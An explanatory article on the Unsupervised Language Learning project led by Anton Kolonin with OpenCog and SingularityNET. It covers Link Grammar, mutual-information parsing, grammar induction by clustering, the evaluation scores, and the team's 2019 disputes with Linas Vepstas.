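# Anton Kolonin's Unsupervised Language Learning project with OpenCog and SingularityNET

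## What the project set out to learn

The Unsupervised Language Learning (ULL) project was an attempt, under Anton Kolonin, to have a computer work out the grammar of a language from plain text. It grew out of a 2014 proposal by Linas Vepstas and Ben Goertzel, followed a plan from 2017, and produced its two main conference papers in 2018 and 2019. "Unsupervised" means that the program receives sentences without labels showing which words are nouns or which noun is the subject of which verb.

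The project aimed to produce a dictionary that lists words, or classes of words, and the ways each may combine with others. A parser, a program that works out the structure of sentences, can load the dictionary and use it on new text. A person can also find the entry behind a bad parse and correct it. Neural language models capture a good deal of grammar, but they have no such entries to correct. Goertzel, Suárez-Madrigal and Yu (2020) point out in *Guiding Symbolic Natural Language Grammar Induction via Transformer-Based Sequence Probabilities* that it is hard to read the rules off a network's connections.

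### Link Grammar

The ULL dictionaries follow Link Grammar, a theory of syntax that Daniel Sleator and Davy Temperley published in 1991. Link Grammar joins pairs of words directly, whereas many theories break a sentence into nested phrases. "The small kids play football" has four links: "the" to "kids", "small" to "kids", "kids" to "play", and "play" to "football". Each link has a type, such as subject or object.

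Half of a link is a connector. OpenCog's *An Introduction to the Link Grammar Parser* compares words to blocks with connectors sticking out of them. A connector has a type and a direction, with "+" for right and "-" for left, and a right-pointing connector on one word fits a left-pointing connector of the same type on a later word. A toy dictionary for the example sentence could look like this:

```
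the:            D+;
small:          A+;
kids football:  {A-} & {D-} & (S+ or O-);
play:           S- & {O+};
```

Here D stands for determiner, A for adjective, S for subject and O for object. "&" means that the word needs both connectors, "or" means that it needs exactly one of them, and curly brackets mark a connector as optional. Among connectors that point the same way, those further left in the entry must link to nearer words. So the adjective must be closer to "kids" than the determiner is, which permits "the small kids" and rules out "small the kids". In the sentence as a whole, links may not cross, and every word must be connected to all the others, at least indirectly.

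A disjunct is one full set of connectors that a word uses together in a sentence. The toy entry for "kids" covers eight disjuncts, because the adjective and the determiner may each be present or absent and the noun may be subject or object. In the example, "kids" uses A- & D- & S+, while "football" uses only O-. A disjunct carries more information than a traditional part of speech. For instance, S- & O+ identifies verbs with an object, which a school grammar would just call "verbs". Real dictionaries are much bigger. In 2019, Vepstas wrote in the mailing-list thread *Testing the same unsupervisedly learned grammars on different kinds of corpora* that the hand-written English dictionary had roughly 8,000 rules.

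A program that starts from raw text has no D, A, S or O to work with. The connectors it can write down at first carry the names of other words. Goertzel and colleagues give this entry as an illustration:

```
kids: small- & the-;
```

This entry lets "kids" link left to "small" and further left to "the", as in "the small kids". In the full sentence, the disjunct would also need play+. The entry is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't cover "the noisy kids" or "a small dog". It becomes useful as grammar only once the program has grouped "small" with "noisy" and "kids" with "dogs", and has replaced the names of words with the names of classes.

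Parses can be labelled or unlabelled. The standard English dictionary gives "the small kids play football" a labelled parse, with the types Dmc, A, Sp and Ou on its four links (the lower-case letters refine the type; the "p" in Sp, for instance, marks a plural subject). The unlabelled parse links the same four pairs of words without the types, so it doesn't show which word is the subject and which is the object. OpenCog's *Language learning*, a wiki page on the wider effort, describes how to get from unlabelled parses to labelled ones. Each linked pair of words starts with its own link type, so "some text" and "more text" have different types. If "some" and "more" turn out to behave alike, the program merges them into one class and needs only one type for both pairs.

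### The 2014 proposal

Vepstas and Goertzel (2014), in *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus*, started from a complaint about the two usual ways of giving a computer knowledge of a language. Either experts write rules, or experts annotate a corpus (a large body of text) and a program learns from the annotations. Both routes need people to formalise a language by hand, and Vepstas and Goertzel thought language too complex and too varied for anyone to finish that job. Their alternative was a loop:

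1. Take words as the objects.
2. Look for correlations between objects. For words this starts with the mutual information of word pairs, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts.
3. Express the correlations as links.
4. Cluster objects that behave alike into classes.
5. Take the classes as the new objects and go back to step 2.

For step 4 they wanted a criterion in the spirit of Occam's razor: a class should earn its place by making the whole description shorter. In their sketch, words $A$ and $B$ belong in a class $C$ if, for any other word $W$,

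$$H(W,C) + H(A \in C) + H(B \in C) < H(W,A) + H(W,B)$$

where $H$ is entropy, roughly the amount of information a description takes. The left side is the cost of describing how $W$ combines with the class, plus the cost of recording that $A$ and $B$ are members. The right side is the cost of describing the two words separately. They warned readers not to take this version literally, because the relationships that matter are more complicated than word pairs.

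Vepstas and Goertzel expected much of the learning to come from repeating the same procedure. In their example, an early pass puts "book" and "dog" in one class, which amounts to "noun", because both occur in phrases like "the book has" and "the dog has". A later pass can split that class into animate and inanimate things, because dogs are described as barking and books are not. The two expected the finer distinction to improve the coarse one as well, by removing words that didn't belong among the nouns. Eventually the procedure was supposed to reach meaning, and to recognise that "Ben ate a cookie" and "A cookie will be eaten by Ben" express one relation between an eater and a thing eaten.

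In their proposal, Vepstas and Goertzel assumed a formalism like Link Grammar, a parser, and a format for semantic relations, and asked the program to fill in the content for a particular language. The program did not have to discover that sentences consist of linked words. They also expected it to need a great deal of text, and guessed that Wikipedia might be large enough and that the Web certainly was.

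The ULL team started with a much smaller task than the 2014 proposal described. Claudia Castillo Domenech and Andrés Suárez Madrigal joined the project as master's students at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. In their 2018 thesis, *Statistical parsing and unambiguous word representation in OpenCog's Unsupervised Language Learning project*, they report that the team was experimenting with a single forward pass through the syntactic part of the loop, with no feedback from semantics and no second round. They expected limited results from one pass because the proposal relied on repetition to correct early mistakes, so the scores from that pass are not a fair test of the whole 2014 idea.

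### The team and its two code bases

OpenCog is an open-source software framework for building artificial general intelligence, designed largely by Goertzel. Its central component, the AtomSpace, is a database that stores knowledge as a graph. OpenCog became a founding member of SingularityNET in 2017. SingularityNET set out to build a decentralised open market for AI programs, and the ULL code is in SingularityNET's public repository.

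Others had tried to implement the proposal before Kolonin's team. Rohit Shinde had taken on an implementation for the OpenCog Foundation, and his *Unsupervised Language Learning* describes the task as extracting both grammar and semantic relations. Vepstas also wrote an implementation inside the AtomSpace. When the two students arrived, they found an alpha version of a parser that was complicated to install and lacked thorough documentation. It was also unclear which texts had been used to produce the earlier results.

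Goertzel, then at the robot maker Hanson Robotics, advised the thesis, and the students thanked Kolonin for constantly organising their efforts. Alex Glushchenko ran many of the later tests, Man Hin Leung designed a file format for the parses, and Oleg Baskov co-wrote both conference papers. Vepstas had helped originate the method and, by his own account, had written half the code the team built on. He was in the middle of experiments on the later stages when Goertzel reassigned him. He suspended his own version in the autumn of 2018 and resumed it in June 2019. In between, he argued with the team at length on its mailing list.

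By then there were two separate systems. In *June 2019 Mini Dictionaries*, Vepstas (2019) describes the ULL code as partly derived from his own but different in many important ways, above all in using text files and Python tools instead of the AtomSpace. This matches SingularityNET's repository, which is a Python package built on standard scientific libraries. Its most relevant programs here are the Grammar Learner, which turns parses into a dictionary, and the Grammar Tester, which parses text with that dictionary and scores the result.

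Vepstas thought the move was a mistake. He wanted everything in the AtomSpace so that the same algorithms for counting, linking and clustering could later run on synonyms, word senses and pronouns without a redesign. He told Kolonin that inventing new file formats "is a well-paved road to hell." But according to OpenCog's own wiki page, counting word pairs through the AtomSpace might be ten or even a hundred times slower than in purpose-built code. The team planned a single pass over syntax, so it would face the slowness immediately, while the benefits of generality would come later.

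### What the two papers promised

Both papers appeared at the annual conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI). *Unsupervised Language Learning in OpenCog* (Glushchenko, Suárez Madrigal, Kolonin, Goertzel, Castillo Domenech, Leung and Baskov, 2018) presented the approach, the software pipeline then under construction and some intermediate results. The researchers acknowledged that the entire goal might be too ambitious and not fully achievable, and they wanted to find out how far grammar learning could go.

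A year later five of them, without Castillo Domenech and Leung, made a more practical case in *Programmatic Link Grammar Induction for Unsupervised Language Learning* (Glushchenko, Suarez and colleagues, 2019). They argue that a formal grammar, though only an approximation to a natural language, is an important tool for any program that has to understand one. Tools that depend on human labour exist only for the most popular languages, but a method that needs only text could in principle serve the rest. Kolonin was the corresponding author, and the group thanked Vepstas in the acknowledgements for "insightful discussions and critique".

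The argument is reasonable, but the languages that most need the method lack a trusted grammar to check the learned one against. Castillo Domenech and Suarez Madrigal restricted their experiments to English for this reason.

### How to score a learned grammar

The test parses a sentence with the learned dictionary and compares the links with those of a reference parse. The team had two kinds of reference. "Silver" parses come straight from the hand-written English dictionary. "Gold" parses also draw on a person's judgement, which matters because parses from the English dictionary are sometimes wrong, as examples in the thesis show. The choice of gold sentences caused some disagreement. Kolonin explained that the team had drawn them at random from a collection of children's books. Vepstas (2019), in the thread *100 sentences for GC*, was willing to call them "interesting" but maybe not "golden".

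The comparison yields three numbers. Precision is the share of the produced links that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference links that the parser produced. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the sentence is "the small kids play football outside", and the reference has five links: the–kids, small–kids, kids–play, play–football and play–outside. A parser also produces five: the–small, small–kids, kids–play, play–football and football–outside. Three match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. If the parser had produced only the three correct links, precision would be 1, recall would still be 0.6, and F1 would rise to 0.75.

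The parser in this example only joins each word to the next one. It uses no knowledge of English but still gets an F1 score of 0.6, because many English links connect neighbouring words. An F1 score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial method like this one.

Vepstas, who used the same kind of comparison for his own dictionaries, called it obviously flawed but better than nothing. The reference dictionary records what linguists think English is like, and there is no reason to expect statistics over raw text to produce the same links; he found it remarkable that they overlap as much as they do. Missing a link to a full stop also lowers the score as much as missing a subject. Reference parses can contain loops, where three words all link to one another, but a method that builds trees cannot produce them. A tree over six words has five links, so if the reference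 has seven, recall can't exceed 5/7, and even a tree with no wrong links gets an F1 of only 0.83.

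## How raw text was turned into parses

The first half of the ULL pipeline turned plain text into unlabelled parses. Castillo Domenech and Suarez Madrigal revised and tested this half for their 2018 thesis, following an unsupervised parser from Deniz Yuret's 1998 doctoral thesis at MIT. The program counts how often words occur near one another and converts the counts into mutual information. It then links the words of each sentence so that the total mutual information of the linked pairs is high. Counting and parsing are separate steps, so the program can take its counts from one text and parse another.

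### Cleaning and choosing the text

A cleaning program put each sentence on its own line and converted everything to lower case. It replaced numbers, dates, times and web addresses with placeholders and reduced the different styles of quotation mark to two. It deleted words longer than 25 characters and sentences longer than 25 tokens, counting each word, punctuation mark or other standalone symbol as a token.

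Cleaning leaves fewer distinct tokens, so each one has a higher count. For example, it merges "The" with "the", but also the name "Bill" with the noun "bill". In setup instructions for his own pipeline that he updated until 2022, Vepstas (2013) strongly discourages almost all such preparation because it lowers the quality of the data. The length limit also removed a lot of difficult material. Of the about one million words in the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose printed in 1961, only 482,000 remained after cleaning.

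The 2014 proposal had suggested learning from Wikipedia, but an encyclopedia turned out to be poor training text. Vepstas explains that it has few pronouns and action verbs, and that the program treats its many lists and tables as sentences. The two students instead assembled a series of texts of increasing difficulty. The sizes below are for the cleaned texts and count punctuation marks as words.

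| Text | Sentences | Total words | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turtle" language | 12 | 48 | 16 |
| Simple English, no ambiguity | 36 | 206 | 19 |
| Simple English, with ambiguity | 88 | 573 | 43 |
| Child-directed speech | 38,000 | 130,000 | 4,000 |
| Gutenberg children's books | 207,000 | 2.7 million | 40,000 |
| Brown corpus | 35,000 | 482,000 | 43,000 |
| Penn Treebank sample | 2,285 | 38,000 | 6,000 |

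Turtle is a notation from semantic web programming in which every statement has three words, such as "tuna isa fish" or "parrot has wing". The simple English texts have sentences like "Cake is a food now". The ambiguous version adds "saw", which can be a noun or a verb, and "board", which can be a writing surface or a group of directors. The child-directed speech is speech from adults to children. The Penn Treebank sample contains Wall Street Journal articles with parse trees, which the students used as a gold standard.

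The project used the small texts to separate faults in the method from the difficulties of real English. Stanford's natural language processing group describes a related idea in which a single learner starts with very short sentences, whose structure is easy to guess, and gradually adds longer ones.

### Three ways of counting pairs

The students compared three ways of counting word pairs:

- **Random parses.** The Link Grammar parser has a mode that links words at random. The program takes 100 random parses of each sentence and counts the linked pairs.
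- **Window.** The program counts every pair of words at most six positions apart, once each.
- **Weighted window.** The program counts the same pairs but adds 6/d for each, where d is the distance between the words. Neighbours add 6, words two positions apart add 3, and words six positions apart add 1.

In "the small kids play football", the plain window counts all ten word pairs equally. The weighted window gives the adjacent words "the" and "small" four times the weight of "the" and "football", which are four positions apart.

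Random parses also tend to link neighbouring words, although nobody built that preference in. A five-word sentence has 55 possible trees without crossing links. Two given neighbours share a link in 30 of them, as do the first and last words, because no other link can cross theirs. Two words with one word between them share a link in only 14. A ten-word sentence has 246,675 such trees, so 100 random parses are a small sample.

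### Mutual information

The program turns the counts into a score for each ordered pair, which the project's texts call FMI, for fractional mutual information:

$$\mathrm{FMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{N(x,y)\,N(*,*)}{N(x,*)\,N(*,y)}$$

$N(x,y)$ is the number of times $x$ appears somewhere to the left of $y$. The star stands for any word, so $N(x,*)$ counts all pairs with $x$ on the left, $N(*,y)$ all pairs with $y$ on the right, and $N(*,*)$ all pairs.

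Suppose the program has counted 64 pairs. "Small" is on the left in 8 of them, "kids" is on the right in 8, and the pair "small … kids" occurs 4 times. By chance alone, that pair would occur 8 × 8 / 64 = 1 time. It occurred four times as often, so its score is the base-2 logarithm of 4, which is 2 bits. A score of zero means the pair is as common as expected by chance, and a negative score means it is rarer. The reversed pair, "kids … small", has its own count and score.

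The scores are unreliable for rare words. Vepstas (2019), in *Testing the same unsupervisedly learned grammars on different kinds of corpora*, points out that a word seen only once has occurred once with each of its neighbours, so the counts give no basis for preferring any of them. He thought a word had to be seen at least five times before the parser could do better than chance. The formula still ranks the neighbours, and because $N(*,y)$ is in the denominator, the rarest one usually scores highest, whatever its grammatical role.

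Even a large text contains many rare words. Vepstas guessed that only 5,000 to 8,000 of the words in the children's books occurred more than five times.

### Why high scores should reveal syntax

Yuret used the term "lexical attraction" for the likelihood that two words are related in a sentence. He assumed that each word depends on only one other word, the one it links to. The probability of a sentence is then the product of the probabilities of its words, times a correction for every link. In logarithms, this becomes

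$$\log_2 P(\text{sentence}) = \sum_{\text{words}} \log_2 P(w) \; + \sum_{\text{links}} \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The first sum is the same however the words are linked, and the second is the total mutual information of the links, so the tree with the highest total mutual information also makes the sentence most probable. A link worth 2 bits makes the sentence four times as probable as it would be if those two words were independent. Yuret concluded that searching for the model that makes the text most probable would uncover syntactic relations in the process.

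The equation picks out the best tree under Yuret's assumption, but it doesn't guarantee that the tree's links are grammatical. "Doctor" and "nurse", for example, often occur together without either being the subject or object of the other. Yuret expected the links to match grammatical ones because he thought syntax and meaning support each other. Someone who knows what kids and football are can guess who plays what from the words alone, and Yuret cited evidence that children use such knowledge before they know any rules of syntax.

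### Building the tree

The parser builds what the project calls an MST parse, after the maximum spanning tree, the tree that reaches every word with the highest total score. It works as follows:

1. Link the two words with the highest score.
2. Look at the links that would attach a new word to the words already connected, and add the one with the highest score that doesn't cross an existing link.
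3. Repeat step 2 until every word is connected or no permitted link is left.

The procedure is fast, but it can miss the best tree because links may not cross. For example, four words A, B, C and D might have scores of 5 for A–C, 4 for B–D, 3 each for A–B and B–C, and 0 for the other pairs. The parser starts with A–C, which rules out B–D, and ends with a total of 8. The tree made of B–D, A–B and B–C has no crossings and totals 10. An algorithm by Jason Eisner always finds the best tree without crossings, but the students thought it was harder to implement in OpenCog.

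They also tried scoring links in two ways, using either FMI alone or FMI plus 1/d, where d is the distance between the two words. The second method added 1 bit for neighbouring words and half a bit for words two positions apart. Both methods effectively ruled out links between words more than 16 positions apart.

A small example shows why distance matters. Suppose that six of the 12 Turtle sentences contain "isa", that two of these six end in "fish", and that "tuna" occurs only in "tuna isa fish". (These frequencies are invented.) The scores come out as follows:

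| Pair | Plain window, FMI alone | Weighted window, FMI plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| tuna–isa | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| isa–fish | 1.58 | 2.95 |
| tuna–fish | 2.58 | 2.74 |

With the plain window and FMI alone, the parser links "tuna" to "fish" and then "tuna" to "isa". It does not link the verb to its complement, because "isa" is common and "fish" is rare. When distance counts in both steps, the parser produces the right links, tuna–isa and isa–fish. The bonus alone would not have been enough, since tuna–fish would still have scored higher, 3.08 to 3.00.

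A similar error appears in output from Vepstas's version of the parser. In *Language-learning status*, a message from April 2017, Vepstas printed its parse of "this is a test". The links are is–a at 2.86 bits, this–test at 2.81 and this–is at 2.19. A grammarian would choose this–is, is–test and a–test, so the parser got one of the three links right, while joining each word to the next would have got two right.

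### How good the parses were

The students compared six methods, combining three ways of counting with two ways of scoring. They report that the quality of the parses varied but always exceeded that of random parses, and that taking distance into account improved the results. The best method depended on how complex the text was, and they concluded that a good unsupervised parser should assess a text's complexity before choosing how to parse it.

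Wrong parses of the simple English text included misplaced links to articles, negations and adverbs of time. On the harder texts, some of the disagreement between the parser and the reference came from dividing the text into words differently, for example at apostrophes, and had little to do with grammar.

Random parses are easier to beat than those made by simply joining each word to the next. On the project's mailing list in May 2019, Kolonin discussed scores of 0.67 to 0.72 for these "sequential" parses, and said they fitted his impression that two thirds to three quarters of the links in English join neighbouring words. In June he wrote that MST parses were even less accurate than sequential ones. So the program had extracted some information about syntax from the text, but not enough to match a method that uses no training text.

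This also makes the benefit of distance harder to interpret. A preference for short links makes the parses more sequential, so scores would rise even if the mutual information contributed nothing new. The students wanted a reference built on the same assumptions as their parser before they relied heavily on the finding.

In the same 2019 thread, the team discussed how to combine mutual information with the distance between words. Suarez Madrigal noted that mutual information varied over about two orders of magnitude, so the distance term needed separate tuning for each case. Goertzel proposed multiplying the mutual information by a factor that was larger for close words. Kolonin imagined an adjustable setting from 0, for pure MST parses, to 1, for sequential parses, and suggested that English might belong at about 0.7 and Russian at about 0.5.

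Vepstas remembered Yuret's accuracy as above 80% and thought that the team should match it, but when he looked it up, he found a typical precision of about 65%, 75% at best, and a recall of 40% to 50%. The typical figures correspond to an F1 between 0.50 and 0.57. Suarez Madrigal added that Yuret had scored only the links between content words, which leaves out articles and other small words, so the figures aren't comparable with the project's. Goertzel found an accuracy of 53% in a later paper by Yuret, measured against parses derived from the Penn Treebank. Low scores were normal in this field, and Stanford NLP described them as still "unacceptably low" after decades of effort.

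### Separating word senses

The students also tried to improve the input by separating the different senses of a word. "Saw" can be a tool or the past tense of "see", so its pair counts mix two uses. The students used AdaGram, a program by Bartunov and colleagues that builds on a neural network called Skip-Gram. Skip-Gram learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word by predicting the words around it. Because each word has only one vector, its most common sense tends to dominate. AdaGram allows several vectors per word, up to a set maximum, and the number depends partly on how often the word appears.

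After training, AdaGram labelled each occurrence of an ambiguous word with its apparent sense. The parser could then treat the senses as different words and count their pairs separately. The students tested this on the simple English text with ambiguity and on the children's books. They found either a slight improvement in the parses or no significant change.

Only two words in the simple English text were deliberately ambiguous, so separating word senses could help only a little there. In the children's books, it may also have hurt, because splitting a word into two senses divides its occurrences between them, and many words already had too few.

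### Does the method ignore context?

In *On Unsupervised Training of Link Grammar Based Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2022) objects to the assumption behind Yuret's equation. Yuret treats a sentence as a tree that grows from one root word, and assumes that the probability of a word depends only on the word directly before it on its branch. Mikhaylovskiy argues that it depends on the whole path back to the root and on the context outside the sentence. In "she drank a glass of milk", the path runs from "drank" to "glass" to "of". "Of" is more likely after "drank a glass" than after "broke a glass", but Yuret's model uses only "glass" to predict it.

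Mikhaylovskiy compares this to estimating the probability of a long sequence of words from its last two. He concludes that searching for the tree with the most mutual information has no sound basis, and notes that this is consistent with the unimpressive results of parsers that use this method.

Mikhaylovskiy is right that the assumption is false, so the highest-scoring tree is not guaranteed to be the most probable one. But a parser can choose the right links without estimating the sentence's probability correctly, as long as it scores the right tree above the wrong ones. The association between "glass" and "of" may be strong enough for that, whatever the verb. Only experiments can show how often this works, and he reports none. The weak results may also have other causes, such as rare words and a parser that can miss the best tree.

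His correction also treats the branches of the tree as independent of one another, an assumption he says needs a separate discussion. This leaves out context that matters a great deal for grammar, because a verb's subject and object are on different branches. In "the small kids play football", the pair scores don't prevent "play" from taking two subjects, because the parser scores each link without regard to the verb's other links. Including the longer path back to the root doesn't prevent this either.

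Some evidence suggests that adding context alone was not enough. The team later took word-pair scores from a neural network, so the same pair had different scores in different sentences. When Vepstas tested a dictionary learned from the resulting parses, it did worse than one learned from sequential parses.

The objection applies most directly to a system that stops at word pairs. The ULL pipeline then collected disjuncts, which can require a verb to have exactly one subject.

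## How parses became a dictionary, and how well it worked

The second half of the ULL pipeline consists of the Grammar Learner and the Grammar Tester. *Programmatic Link Grammar Induction for Unsupervised Language Learning* describes both programs and reports the team's best results up to 2019.

### From parses to rules

The Grammar Learner works in four steps:

1. Cut each parse into disjuncts. For every word, the program writes down the words it links to as connectors, with their directions.
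2. Describe each word by its disjuncts. The program builds a table with a row for each word and a column for each disjunct, and enters 1 if the word ever occurred with that disjunct and 0 if it didn't.
3. Group words whose rows are identical or similar.
4. Write the rules. The program replaces the words inside the disjuncts with their classes, and gives each class the disjuncts of all its members.

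Suppose the text consists of "small kids play", "noisy kids play" and "small dogs play", and the parses link each adjective to its noun and each noun to its verb. After the second step, the program has this:

| Word | Disjuncts seen |
|---|---|
| small | kids+ or dogs+ |
| noisy | kids+ |
| kids | small- & play+ or noisy- & play+ |
| dogs | small- & play+ |
| play | kids- or dogs- |

The strictest way to group words is Identical Lexical Entries (ILE), which puts two words in a class only if they have the same disjuncts. Here it groups nothing, because all five words have different disjuncts. The resulting dictionary accepts the three training sentences and rejects "noisy dogs play". ILE would group "small" with "noisy" and "kids" with "dogs" only if the text also contained that sentence. Kolonin acknowledged that ILE overfits, meaning it fits the training text closely but handles new sentences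 poorly.

A looser method notices that "small" and "noisy" share one of their two disjuncts, as do "kids" and "dogs", while no other pair shares any. If it merges both pairs, the dictionary becomes:

```
small noisy:  AB+;
kids dogs:    AB- & BC+;
play:         BC-;
```

The three classes are A, B and C, and each link type is named after the two classes it joins. This dictionary accepts "noisy dogs play", which was not in the program's input. But looser grouping can also merge words that don't belong together, which makes the dictionary accept nonsense.

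The team's main looser method was agglomerative clustering, which it called ALE, for Agglomerating Lexical Entries. It starts with every word in its own class and keeps merging the most similar classes until it reaches a target number of classes. Glushchenko and colleagues tried to choose the target automatically, using an index of how well separated the classes are, but the index was always close to zero on the larger texts. They tried targets of 20, 50, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 instead.

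The team had earlier compressed each word's row into a short vector and grouped the vectors with K-means, a standard clustering method. This gave totally different classes when the program started from different random numbers. Using the table of ones and zeros gave more stable classes and stopped very common words from dominating the comparison. But it also discarded the counts, so a disjunct seen once with a word was treated the same as one seen a thousand times. For the children's books, the program compared words by their single connectors rather than by whole disjuncts.

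An optional last step merges classes whose rules overlap enough. The program measures the overlap of two sets of disjuncts by dividing the number they share by the number that occur in either. It can also arrange the classes in a tree, from narrow to broad, by gradually lowering the required overlap.

### What the 2019 paper found

Besides F1, the Grammar Tester reports parse-ability (PA), the average share of a sentence's words that the parser recognises with the learned dictionary:

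$$\mathrm{PA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

$N$ is the number of sentences, $n_i$ is the number of words in sentence $i$, and $k_i$ is how many of those words the parser recognises. If the parser recognises all five words of one sentence and six of the ten words of another, PA is 80%. PA does not measure whether the links are correct.

The team generated about 100 dictionaries from three texts and published the best scores. It used MST parses for some dictionaries and reference parses for others. A person wrote the reference parses for the simple English text, and those for the other two texts came from the hand-written English dictionary. In the table, "G" means that the program also merged classes with overlapping rules.

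| Text | Input parses | Grouping | F1 of input | F1 of dictionary | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English | Reference | ILE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Simple English | Reference | ALE, 400 classes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Simple English | MST | ILE, G | 0.71 | 0.72 | 100% |
| Simple English | MST | ALE, 400 classes | 0.71 | 0.73 | 100% |
| Child-directed speech | Reference | ILE | 1.0 | 0.98 | 99% |
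| Child-directed speech | Reference | ALE, 400 classes | 1.0 | 0.97 | 99% |
| Child-directed speech | MST | ILE, G | 0.68 | 0.45 | 71% |
| Child-directed speech | MST | ALE, 400 classes, G | 0.68 | 0.50 | 82% |
| Children's books | Reference | ALE, 50 classes | 1.0 | 0.61 | 90% |
| Children's books | Reference | ALE, 500 classes | 1.0 | 0.55 | 56% |
| Children's books | MST | ALE, 500 classes | 0.52 | 0.48 | 81% |

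The perfect scores on simple English are little evidence of how well the learner groups words, since that text has only 55 different words and a target of 400 classes can't have forced any of them together. The child-directed speech is a better test. There, the learner did almost perfectly with reference parses, but with MST parses the dictionary scored well below the parses it came from.

Glushchenko and colleagues found a correlation of 93% to 100% between the F1 scores of MST parses and those of the dictionaries learned from them. They concluded that the quality of the input parses was the major obstacle to a good grammar. For the children's books, their table only partly supports this. Perfect parses raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.55 with 500 classes, and the best score from perfect parses was 0.61. So with those settings, the learner lost more than a third of the possible score even from perfect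 parses.

The right number of classes is also less settled than the paper suggests. The paper recommends about 500 for real English and reports that F1 falls rapidly with fewer, but its best result on the books came from 50. Below 50 classes, the Link Grammar parser became extremely slow and crashed on some sentences.

PA was a poor predictor of F1. The two rose together on some texts, were unrelated on another, and moved in opposite directions on a cleaned version of the children's books. This is a problem for languages without reference parses, where only PA is available.

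### The April 2019 test

In April 2019 Kolonin reported a new test on the children's books, with direct speech removed. The learner used ILE. Its input was parses produced with the hand-written English dictionary, and the same parses served as the reference. The test therefore measured whether the learner could recover a grammar from correct parses of the sentences it was tested on, not whether it could learn from raw text.

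| Sentences tested | PA | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.69% | 0.65 |
| Every word occurs at least 5 times | 100% | 1.00 |
| Every word occurs at least 10 times | 100% | 1.00 |
| Every word occurs at least 50 times | 100% | 1.00 |
| At most 5 words long | 70.06% | 0.72 |
| At most 10 words long | 66.60% | 0.69 |

Vepstas was delighted at first because he thought the program had learned a word's grammar from five examples. When he learned where the parses came from, he called the result "a kind-of unit-test", a check that the code had no bugs. Goertzel thought it was more significant than that. There are many ways to group words and write rules, and the team now had a combination that worked when the parses were good. He thought the remaining problem was to get good enough parses without supervision.

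Vepstas's second reading fits the evidence better. ILE stores the disjuncts it has seen, so a perfect score on its own training sentences mostly reflects storage. The 0.65 is odd because a program that stores everything should also parse training sentences with rare words. The learner could filter out rare words before grouping, which may explain the failures, but the published scores are not enough to confirm this. The threshold of five also came from the choice of test. In June, Kolonin reported that most of the gain came from requiring two occurrences of each word, with no further improvement after that.

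Kolonin had planned to repeat the test with MST parses, and he expected less impressive results. By June the team had compared dictionaries learned from several kinds of parses. He concluded that sequential parses, which join each word to the next, "rock", while MST and random parses "suck". The correlation between parse quality and dictionary quality was 1.0.

### Can the learner filter out bad links?

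Vepstas thought such a correlation was a sign of a broken learner. He believed the steps after parsing should filter out noise, because wrong links scatter over many disjuncts while right ones keep producing the same few. He predicted that if the team took perfect parses and made 30% of the links wrong at random, the learned grammar would still be more than 80% accurate. He admitted he couldn't prove it, and proposed a series of tests with error rates from 1% to 50%.

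Goertzel expected him to be right given enough data, but doubted that the children's books were enough. He also said the MST parses had error rates well above 30%, so they needed improving either way. He favoured getting better parses from neural networks, perhaps with the learned grammar feeding back into the parser. But he called the noise experiment important and asked Kolonin to add it to the list. The thread ran for another two months, and nobody posted a result.

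The filter depends on weights. In Vepstas's example, a parser links a word correctly in seven sentences out of ten. If the dictionary treats all ten disjuncts alike, it has a 7 in 10 chance of using a good one in the next sentence, which is no better than the parses. To do better, it must prefer some disjuncts to others. Vepstas suggested scoring each pair of a word $w$ and a disjunct $d$ by mutual information, as the parser already did for pairs of words:

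$$\mathrm{MI}(w,d) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,d)}{p(w,*)\,p(*,d)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all observations, and the star stands for any word or any disjunct. Link Grammar lets a dictionary attach a cost to each disjunct, and the parser favors disjuncts with lower costs, so the cost could be the negative of this score.

The team had not yet explored costs when Vepstas raised them, and its table of ones and zeros discarded the counts he wanted to use. He had said that an unweighted dictionary would be about as accurate as its input, and the team found roughly that on simple English and on the books. The correlation in the 2019 paper is therefore weaker evidence against his position than it seems.

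His proposal has difficulties too. A word in a tree has about two links on average. If links are wrong independently 30% of the time, a word with two links gets both right only 49% of the time, so seven good disjuncts out of ten, as in the example, is too high. Mutual information also overrates rare disjuncts, as it does rare words. Suppose "kids" accounts for 1,000 of a million observations. A faulty disjunct that occurs once, on "kids", scores about 10 bits, while a correct one that occurs 200 times on "kids" and 20,000 times in all scores only 3.3. Vepstas dealt with this in his own dictionaries by first deleting rare words and disjuncts, and he said he didn't know which weighting was best.

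The hardest problem is that a parser makes systematic mistakes. In the thread *100 sentences for GC*, Vepstas appealed to the central limit theorem, which describes how the average of many independent observations settles around its expected value. But if the parser consistently links "tuna" to "fish" and not to the verb, more text gives the wrong disjunct a larger count. Goertzel asked him to explain why the theorem applied, since the parser also imposes constraints, such as the ban on crossing links, that should influence the grammar however much text there is. Vepstas had already conceded that he might be misapplying it. A test with random errors would have been easier than the real task, so passing it would have supported his argument less than failing it would have weakened it.

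### Links without types

Vepstas also objected to what the team was measuring. When Kolonin circulated the first 100 hand-checked reference parses in March 2019, they listed pairs of linked words but no link types. Kolonin thought this was enough, because anyone with all the links in a sentence can work out the disjuncts.

Vepstas answered with "I saw wood" and "I saw some wood". He read the first as being about cutting and the second as being about seeing. Both contain the links I–saw and saw–wood, so the unlabelled parses don't distinguish the two verbs. A good dictionary would have two entries for "saw", one joining a performer of actions to a material that can be shaped, and the other joining an observer to something visible. A chainsaw could then be the subject of the first verb but not of the second, and a dog the reverse. ("I saw some wood" can be about cutting too, so the sentences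 don't separate the senses as neatly as he suggested.)

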